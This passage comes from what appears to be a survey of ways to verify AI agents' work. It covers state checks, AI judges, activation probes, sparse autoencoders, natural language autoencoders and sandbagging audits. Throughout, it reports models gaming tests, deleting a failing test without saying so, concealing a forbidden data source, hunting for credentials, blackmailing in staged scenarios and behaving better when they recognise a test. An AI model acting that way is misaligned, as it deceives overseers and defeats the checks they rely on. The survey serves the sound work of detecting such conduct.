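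The hash shows that something changed, but not whether the user wanted the change. When a user asked an agent to clear an app's cache to free up space, the rules flagged the change as destructive, while human labellers called it safe. An AI judge could recognise that the user had asked for it, but if a flag from either the rules or the judge is enough to flag the run, the judge can't remove the rules' flag.

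Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, chose the same arrangement for coding agents:

$$H = H_{\text{rule}} \lor H_{\text{judge}}$$

A run counts as harmful ($H = 1$) if the rules or the AI judge find a violation. The rules cover general kinds of state change, such as destructive file operations, along with commands and tools that are harmful in a particular task. In one task, the user asks the agent to deal with old files from a single project. One tool moves only that project's files, while a faster one empties a cache that several projects share. Calling the faster tool breaks a rule, even if the agent's final message sounds careful.

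The judge in SABER reads the transcript and looks for harms that are hard to write as rules, such as steps that do damage only in combination, or advice to run an unsafe command, which changes nothing in the environment until the user follows it. Hu and colleagues ran 13 models on 716 tasks and counted 64.6% of the 9,308 runs as harmful. Neither the judge nor the rules can overrule the other, so a false alarm from either raises that figure. The researchers checked a random fifth of the judged runs by hand and report strong agreement with the automatic labels.

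In both systems, rules check the state and a model reads the transcript or screen, so their results can't separate the effect of the extra evidence from the effect of the different kind of checker. Setia and colleagues come closer to separating the two by using one model throughout. They also ran the fixed checks that came with the filesystem tasks. These caught eight of the 44 harms, while the state judge caught 39. Of the eight harms in which the agent wrote to a different folder, the fixed checks caught none and the state judge caught all. The variants were designed to take routes that the checks didn't cover, so the gap doesn't estimate how often fixed checks fail in ordinary use. It is also weak evidence about how a full state diff would perform, since a diff would list the new file in any folder it covered.

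Setia and colleagues suggest running their verifier once over a set of test tasks rather than continuously, because of its cost and because its verdicts can vary. Developers would then write new fixed checks for the harms that the existing checks missed, and could run those new checks on every later test at almost no cost.

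## Probes that read a model's activations

A probe scores the activations of the model that drove the agent, whereas state checks and AI judges examine what the agent changed or wrote. The model already produces these activations as it runs, so scoring them takes far less compute than having a second model read the run. A probe also needs no access to the shop's database and can produce a score before the agent has finished. But its score is harder to interpret than the result of a database query, because it depends on the examples used to train the probe and on what the activations encode about the agent's work.

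### From labelled runs to a score

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent on a model with published weights and wants a probe for false claims of success. It starts with several thousand finished runs and uses a state check to label each one, 1 for a false success and 0 for a true report. It then passes each run's text through the model again and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token, such as the middle layer at the last token of the final message. Call this vector $h$. A linear probe turns it into a probability:

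$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The vector $w$ has one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and $b$, and uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. If an activation had only two numbers, $h = (1.5, 0.5)$, with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$, the total would be 1.5 and $p$ would be about 0.82. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is as close as possible to the labels. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) applies this formula at each step of an agent's run, using the latest token, to predict success or failure.

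A run has thousands of tokens, so a probe that scores all of them must combine the scores into one. Averaging is simple, but if only ten tokens out of 20,000 carry the signal, they barely change the average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem at Google DeepMind, as they describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained three probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short prompts for training and very long ones for testing.

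| How the probe pools its scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The probe in the last row also scores tokens with a small neural network rather than a linear formula, so pooling may not explain all of its advantage over the other two.

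Next, the shop sets a threshold. It scores a few thousand honest runs that it kept out of training and picks the score that only 1% of them exceed. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by counting a flagged ordinary request as ten times worse than a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare.

Finally, the shop tests the probe on kinds of refund that were not in the training data. If the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the probe could score well by memorising which tasks tend to go wrong.

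### Features found without labels

A probe can find only the property that someone labelled. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a small network that converts an activation into a long list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

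Because only a few features are active at once, many of them respond to something a person can recognise, such as apologies or code that edits a test. Researchers identify what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it most. This can reveal a property that nobody thought to label, but the feature's name is a guess from examples. Building a detector from features still requires labels, because someone has to establish which features correlate with false reports.

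### Whether the work is correct

A probe that detects correct work would come closest to replacing a state check. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) tried to build one for coding agents based on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They ran the agents up to ten times on each of 1,231 software tasks, for a total of 22,714 runs. They tested the program after every edit and labeled each token with the test result from the most recent edit. Linear probes then predicted these labels from activations on tasks outside the training data.

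The best probe for whether the current program passed its tests had an AUROC of 0.83. The best probe for one kind of side effect, whether the agent had broken something that worked at the start, reached 0.75. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50. The signal was usually strongest in the middle layers. Probes could also predict, better than chance, the program's test results up to about 25 steps ahead. Silva and colleagues take this as evidence that agents represent programs before they write them.

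Task difficulty could produce the same result. A probe that detects a hard task can predict failure at any step, including 25 steps before it happens. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten runs get the same score.

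They then compared runs of the same task by the same model, using the repeated attempts in Silva and colleagues' data. Their probes read activations after one, three, five and ten turns and predicted whether the run would eventually fail. The AUROC within a task averaged 0.509 for the Qwen model and 0.513 for Laguna. The Laguna data ruled out a value above about 0.55, but not a smaller effect. The same activations almost perfectly predicted how long the run had been so far and which code repository the agent was working on.

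*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports much better early predictions. After one round of a crafting game, its probes predicted eventual failure with an AUROC of 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. In a shopping test, one probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 after the first round to above 0.92 later. But these figures come from comparing all episodes still in progress, so they may partly reflect differences in task difficulty.

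The comparison within tasks doesn't refute Silva and colleagues' result on the current program, because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final outcome from early in the run. That is harder than judging code the agent has already written and perhaps tested. However, the 0.83 was calculated across different tasks, so some of it may come from differences in task difficulty.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, controlled for task difficulty by comparing programs for the same task. They showed a model four candidate programs, only one of them correct, and tested whether a probe could identify it from the model's activations. They computed the probe's weights by subtracting the average activation for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and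 an earlier version of the method had succeeded 41% to 63% of the time.

In tests of 576 combinations of model, data and method, no single method was best everywhere. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, the best method picked the correct program 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. When the weights came from a set of simple AI-written tasks instead, the same method picked the correct program on BigCodeBench only 16% to 28% of the time, which is about chance.

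Correct and incorrect programs also differ in style, so Ribeiro and colleagues built pairs that differed only in an inserted bug. On BigCodeBench, weights from these pairs separated other such pairs well but were no better at ranking ordinary candidates. A probe that does well on one set of programs may have learned something specific to that set, so the shop would have to test it on its own agent's work.

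### Attempts to cheat the tests

An agent reward hacks when it earns a passing grade by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent can delete the test that exposes a bug, and a state check that relies on the remaining tests would then record a success.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect shortcuts as the agent writes its code. They gave Qwen3-8B up to three turns to solve each programming problem and told it to pass the visible tests by any means. In some runs it could edit those tests. They labelled 173,561 runs, most with an AI judge that was given the problem, the final files and the test results. Each run got one label for whether the agent tried a shortcut and another for whether the shortcut worked, meaning the program passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

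The researchers didn't know in advance which activations would be informative, so they tried 88 candidate probes. At each of 22 layers, the probes used either the average or the last activation, over either all the tokens or only the code. Adding up all 88 scores did best in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Another version scores every token using activations from two layers and averages the eight highest scores.

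The table shows how well several detectors found attempts to cheat on problems outside the training data. The AUROC compares only runs on the same problem, so a detector can't score higher by recognising problems where cheating is more likely.

| Evidence | AUROC within a problem |
|---|---|
| Simple features of the final files | 0.985 |
| Activations while writing, eight highest tokens | 0.987 |
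| Activations after asking the model whether it was truthful | 0.993 |
| Activations while writing, combined with file features | 0.997 |

The combined detector caught 99% of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1% and added about 8 milliseconds. But the file features alone were almost as good. They did slightly better than the eight-token probe when the agent could edit the tests (0.991 against 0.981), probably because an edited test is easy to see in the files. The probe did better when the tests were read-only (0.997 against 0.973). The probe also works before the files are complete, with an AUROC of 0.949 three quarters of the way through the last turn.

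The choice of label made a much larger difference. In runs with editable tests, Jiang and colleagues' activation probes scored 0.133 to 0.650 at finding attempted shortcuts when trained only on successful ones, and 0.962 to 0.998 when trained on attempts. The success label treats a failed attempt as harmless, so the probe learns to give it a low score. The code's owner would presumably want to know that an agent tried to delete a test, even if the attempt failed.

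These results come mainly from one small model whose instructions invited cheating, so they don't show how well the probes would work on agents in ordinary use. Deliberate evasion can also make any probe's score unreliable.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, asked whether a high reward-hacking score means that the agent is about to cheat. They fine-tuned models on harmless examples, on examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures of the two. The models then acted in a simulated household where they could also choose an easy grader or falsely claim that a task was complete. A sparse autoencoder with 8,000 features and a small classifier gave each token of the agent's reasoning a score from 0 to 1. These are the results for the Qwen model:

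| Training examples | Average score | Steps where the agent chose the easy grader |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| Mixture with least reward hacking | 0.82 | 0.3% |
| Middle mixture | 0.28 | 2.5% |
| Mixture with most reward hacking | 0.89 | 22.5% |
| Reward hacking only | 0.97 | 1.0% |

The version with the highest score chose the easy grader in only 1% of its steps, less often than the version with the lowest score. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the score describes a general state of the model that leads to cheating only in some situations.

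They therefore added two kinds of information. One was entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Another input was the context of the decision, including the step number, the previous action and whether a way to cheat was available. A logistic regression used these inputs to predict whether the next action would be bad in any way, such as an invalid move. Its AUROC was 0.565 with the reward-hacking score alone, 0.601 with entropy alone, and 0.667 with all the inputs.

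Adding entropy to the score was less clearly useful for detecting cheating. It lowered the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.744, but it improved results on the measure Wilhelm and Kao prefer, which gives more weight to how many flags are correct. The data contained only 184 cheating actions in 7,322 steps, so neither difference is strong evidence.

### Lies and hidden tasks

A customer who gets a false report may want to know whether the agent lied. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a linear probe for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data as simple statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", each presented once after an instruction to act as an honest person and once after an instruction to act as a deceptive one. The probe learned to tell from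 the activations which instruction the model had received. Training left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 both when a model concealed insider trading and when it deliberately did badly on a test.

Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same instructions on Gemma 2 9B, and its AUROC averaged 0.689 over ten sets of honest and deceptive answers. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model was instructed to lie, but only 0.374 on the MASK known facts set, in which the model lied under pressure about facts it knew. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive. Apollo's probe read a larger model, which may explain some of the gap.

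They then trained probes with many other pairs of instructions. The best single pair raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each set raised it to 0.797, but they made that choice after seeing the results. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The model's activations therefore differ between honest and deceptive answers in nearly every set, but a probe trained on one kind of deception may miss another.

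In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this with more varied training data and more flexible probes. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They also narrowed the target from deception to what they call a knowing falsehood, a statement the model believes is false. In most of their training examples, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript, such as a tool result, so nobody has to guess what the model believes. Their most flexible probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token in the last exchange.

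They tested the probes on agents told to carry out a hidden side task along with the user's task. After each tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answer. The suspicion score was the difference between the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". Smith and colleagues had suggested a similar interrogation, in which a falsehood detector checks a model's answers to follow-up questions.

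The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a test of hidden sabotage, while the best AI monitor that read the agent's actions had 0.977. On another test, BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The monitors cost far more to run, so a probe that only matches them is still useful. But the monitors weren't given the agent's system prompt or reasoning, while the probe read activations from a model that had been told to carry out the sabotage. Some of the probe's small advantage may come from that difference. Because the agents were explicitly instructed to sabotage, these results may not carry over to agents that misbehave on their own initiative.

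### What a positive reading means

Suppose the shop's probe gives a refund run a score of 0.97. The model may have processed an error from the refund tool and claimed success anyway. The score may also be high because the run contains a lot of text about failed refunds, from a customer complaining about an earlier one, or because the run resembles the false successes in the training data in some irrelevant way, such as length.

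Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether a probe can detect lying from a model's activations rather than from its text. They used two models trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so the text alone couldn't have revealed which model was lying. The probe still told the two sets of denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995, and it caught 94% of the lies with a false alarm rate of 3%.

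*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected runs by nine models, several of them closed, and trained probes on the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. In one run, an agent couldn't forward a return label by email because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and told the user it had sent the printable label. GLM's activations may reflect the contradiction between this report and the earlier tool result, since both are in the transcript. A probe used this way can check transcripts with little compute, but it can't detect information found only in the original model's activations.

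Resemblance to the training examples is harder to rule out, because nobody can list every way two runs might be alike. Natarajan and colleagues note that probes like Apollo's often flag fiction and role-play, perhaps because they partly detect the difference between stating facts and making things up. Smith and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether a detector should count fiction as false. Comparing runs of the same task removes the effect of task difficulty, but the runs may still differ in length or what the agent has read.

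Researchers can also test whether the pattern a probe detects affects what the model does. Wilhelm and Kao estimated the direction in activation space that separates reward hacking from harmless behaviour, and subtracted some of it while the agent was running. This reduced cheating in some models trained on mixtures, though not under every setting. The direction therefore has some influence on behaviour, at least in those models, which a correlation alone wouldn't show. But a high score in a particular run still doesn't show that the agent cheated.

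Even a perfect probe can reveal only what the model represents internally, and eliciting latent knowledge has the same limit. An agent may be sincerely wrong about its work, for example because a payment failed after the run ended. Such an agent isn't lying, so a good probe for lies should not flag its message.

By the definition Hollinsworth and colleagues use, a knowing falsehood can also turn out to be true. If the tool wrongly reports an error and the agent claims success anyway, a probe could correctly flag the message even though the customer has the money. A correctness probe has a related weakness. If a coding agent misunderstands the user's request, its activations may indicate that its program is correct because the program does what the agent thinks the user wanted.

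### Screening 100,000 runs

Suppose the shop's agent completes 100,000 runs and makes a false report in 100 of them. A probe with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate flags 95 of the false reports, along with 999 of the 99,900 honest runs. Fewer than 9% of its 1,094 flags are correct. The false alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct. Measuring a rate that low would take many thousands of honest runs, since a test on 1,000 would produce only one false alarm on average.

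A probe with a high AUROC can still perform badly when few false alarms are allowed. For example, a probe might score every false report above 98% of the honest runs but below the other 2%. Its AUROC would be 0.98, but if only 1% of honest runs could be flagged, it would catch none of the false reports.

Scoring every step increases false alarms. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will flag about 39% of harmless runs with 50 steps. The errors probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower this figure, but the shop should still set its threshold using whole runs.

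One way to handle the false alarms is to pass uncertain cases to a slower and more careful check. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if the probe's score} \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a language model} & \text{if it lies between } \tau_1 \text{ and } \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if the score} \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

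Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read about 8% of the prompts, produced fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. These probes screen users' requests for misuse, so their success is evidence that probes can run at scale with little compute, but not that they can verify an agent's work.

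For refunds, the second check could be a database query. The shop would run 1,094 queries instead of 100,000 and clear nearly all of the false alarms, but it would still miss the five false reports that the probe didn't flag. If it also queried a random 5% of the unflagged runs, the share that OpenAI rechecks, it would have about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five. But querying a payment record costs almost nothing, so the shop could check every refund and do without the probe. A probe is more useful when no cheap query can answer the question, such as whether a coding agent passed its tests by recognising the examples in them.

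## Interpretability in safety audits before release

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know what the model tends to do wrong, whereas a shop running an agent wants to know which of its refunds went wrong. The developer can examine training transcripts, saved copies of the model and any activations it chooses to record, and it publishes its findings in a system card, a long report that accompanies the model. In these audits, researchers have mostly used internal state to investigate particular runs. Such case studies can suggest why a model did something, but they don't provide a recall or a false alarm rate.

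### Finding runs worth reading

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a search through transcripts from the model's training. Researchers picked sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a comparison set. An AI model then grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers dropped groups where the feature had an uninteresting cause, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

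In one flagged run, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched the file system for scoring files, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated, although Anthropic regards the result as a valid solution.

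In one run, the model's final report was close to the false reports that state checks catch. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that the five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion.

The transcript shows all of this, and a state diff would have found the deletion with far less work. The internals added evidence about what the model was processing. A feature for self-aware rule breaking activated during the deletion. Researchers also used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe an activation in words. Its descriptions mentioned a grader on about 10% of the tokens, including a worry about a penalty for deleting tests, while the model's own text never mentioned grading. No sparse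 autoencoder feature confirmed this, perhaps because the autoencoder was too small to learn one. Anthropic didn't test whether the apparent concern about a grader affected what the model did.

### Turning activations into sentences

The verbalizer is half of a natural language autoencoder, a method described by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of text. Both halves start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, $R(z)$. Training reduces the average squared error:

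$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction. The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

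Nothing in $\mathcal{L}$ requires the text to be true or even readable. In some early experiments, the verbalizer's text became garbled as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to imagine what a language model would be processing at a given point in a text. This keeps the descriptions readable but, as they acknowledge, introduces unknown biases.

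They checked for a hidden code between the two halves by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

Another check tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to give a random odd number, but its instructions also included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the verbalizer's descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations at that token. This made odd answers more common, with a larger effect than adding a random vector. However,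 small changes to the prompt altered the model's original behaviour, which didn't seem to appear at all through Anthropic's public interface.

The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can also add plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Its claims about a text's general theme are right more often than its claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur over neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues established this by comparing the claims with the text. They can't check a claim that the model is worried about a grader in the same way, so these patterns may not hold for such claims.

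A model with a known secret allows a more direct test. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models (the models that score answers during training) and to hide this. An AI agent then had to discover what the model was hiding. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could succeed without seeing any of the training data, while a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. However, the researchers had placed the natural language autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found the secret. At a later layer, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the reward models. An auditor who didn't already know the answer might choose the wrong layer.

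The method also takes a lot of compute. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so doing this for every token is impractical for transcripts much longer than 10,000 tokens, and agents' runs are often longer than that.

### Mistakes and concealment

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked the model to use a code tool to calculate a sum whose answer is 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Anyone comparing its answer with the transcript would see the mismatch, but wouldn't know whether the model had planned to mislead the user.

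The verbalizer's descriptions suggest that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. They also used an attribution graph, which uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to an output. In the graph, both numbers contributed to the answer, but the earlier 491 had more influence. This is better evidence of where the number came from than of the model's intent. Neither method tested whether changing the activations would change the answer.

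The Mythos Preview card describes a more serious case from an early version of the model. The model was instructed not to read certain database records, but its search query was too broad and returned the answer to its task. It submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. The concealment was already clear from the model's written reasoning, but its internal features helped establish whether it had sought out the answer deliberately. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the query, which suggests that it saw the answer by accident. Features for cheating and privileged information activated once the answer appeared. Anthropic reports that it hasn't seen such cover-ups in the final version.

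### Changing the activations

Researchers tested some of Mythos Preview's features by steering, which means adding a feature's vector to the activations or subtracting it. Wilhelm and Kao did the same with their reward-hacking direction.

In one run, the model had to upload a signed code change but lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the file system for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points. Weakening this feature reduced the search because the model stuck to ordinary methods, but moderately strengthening it also reduced the search because the model more often refused the task as unsafe. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. An investigator therefore can't tell from a high reading whether the model is about to go ahead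 or stop.

The evidence about destructive actions is more consistent. Researchers cut off real coding transcripts just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and had the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less in writing and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or perfectionism had the opposite effect. In runs without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher readings for positive emotions and lower readings for negative emotions and for care. This correlation agrees with the steering results, though only for an earlier version of the model in which the problem was more pronounced.

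### When the model recognises the test

Auditors place a model in staged situations and infer how it will behave in real ones. A model that behaves well only in tests can produce the same audit results as one that behaves well everywhere, and by Huang's result nobody can then tell the two apart from those results alone. A test of ability can also become unreliable if the model recognises it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted its answers.

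Auditors can search a model's text for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic applied the verbalizer at the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing. It found signs that the model recognised a test in 7.6% of turns, most of which showed no sign of this in the text, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. It found signs of recognition in seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work inside the company.

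Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined descriptions of Opus 4.6's internal state at 50 random tokens from each transcript. On ten of 16 evaluations, at least one description referred to a test in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested in its text. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives a figure of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% for real conversations. The rate fell when researchers made prompts more realistic, as expected if it tracks recognition of tests, although some of the drops could have been noise. The method can also underestimate recognition. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, it detected recognition less often than the model expressed it in writing, because 50 tokens were a small sample of a long response.

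Suppressing these signals shows whether recognising a test affects behaviour. During its audits, Anthropic subtracted three vectors related to testing and monitoring from an early version of Mythos Preview. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly through helping users with harmful requests, but stayed below the level of unsteered Opus 4.6. Deception scores barely rose. Subtracting unrelated vectors had smaller effects or no statistically significant ones, so general disruption doesn't explain the whole change.

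The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 originally never blackmailed anyone in a test scenario, but representations of "fake" and "fictional" were active before it replied. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed these representations, the model resorted to blackmail in some runs. It had evidently avoided blackmail partly because it treated the scenario as staged. Suppressing those concepts may disturb others, so the result doesn't show how often the model would blackmail someone in a situation it took to be real from the start.

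Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, says that it suspects it is being tested more often than earlier recent Claude models did. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. For the model's card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects recognition of the test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 received such a score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card offers little or no estimate of how recognition changed those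 choices. If recognising the test made the model more careful, the audit results look better than they should.

An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, on a task that tempts agents to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs with a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison covers a single environment, so peralice calls it very tentative. The experiment didn't measure internals, but it did measure how the model's behaviour changed with what it was told about the test, which cheema finds missing from the card.

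### The sandbagging game

A model that recognises a test might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks a model might do this out of reluctance to behave dishonestly, or to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. The researchers were from the UK's AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which raised their scores on at least one test by at least 10 percentage points. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to attract suspicion. A blue team of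 the same size had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how the models were trained.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labeling all three harmless models sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two models correctly, the same score as calling all five sandbaggers.

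AISI counts ten methods in the study, some of which the researchers tried only after they knew the answers.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed models trained to imitate a weaker model; odd habits made harmless models look guilty |
| Prompting for better performance | Unreliable |
| Posing as different kinds of user | Did not help |
| Deception probes | Correctly indicated one sandbagger on many tests, but raised false alarms on harmless models |
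| Sandbagging probes, sparse autoencoders, and fuzzing (adding random noise inside the model) | Some promise, but only after the game |
| Training on a correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in every sandbagger, but sometimes improved harmless models too |
| Training on other tests, or against refusals | Ineffective |

The probes did better than reading transcripts, but the blue team had trouble trusting them. The team couldn't easily validate the probes' scores or calibrate them on suitable harmless examples, and the red team's double negatives triggered them. Training the model on a single correct answer worked best. This was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because a harmless model can also improve by learning from the example. Removing sandbagging may be enough for a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is.

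One team examined two sandbagging models, both built from Llama 3.3 70B, which is too narrow a sample to estimate a detection rate. Taylor and colleagues also note that the red team directly trained the models to underperform. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might reveal those reasons in its written reasoning, or might resist the training that worked here.

### How mature the methods are

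In May 2026, UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a broader assessment based on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts. It describes methods that read internals as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses in other kinds of oversight. It regards methods more advanced than simple probes as experimental tools for audits. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but depend on properties that may not last, including internal representations that people can interpret.

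Since then, interpretability has been used more widely in audits, but there is less evidence that it has become more reliable. Anthropic has moved from case studies of Mythos Preview to using internals to help score the audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2. The blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 also showed that internals can reveal a weakness that the model's behaviour had hidden. But Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A blinded game like AISI's would be a stronger test of the newer methods, because auditors would have to identify the bad models without accusing the harmless ones.

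## What transcripts and written reasoning show and omit

Activations are hard for outsiders to obtain, but anyone who tests an agent can keep its transcripts. One evaluation can produce hundreds of them, some more than a million tokens long, so researchers use programs and AI models to search them. The results are only as reliable as the search method, and a transcript can record an action without the reason for it.

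### From a question to an error rate

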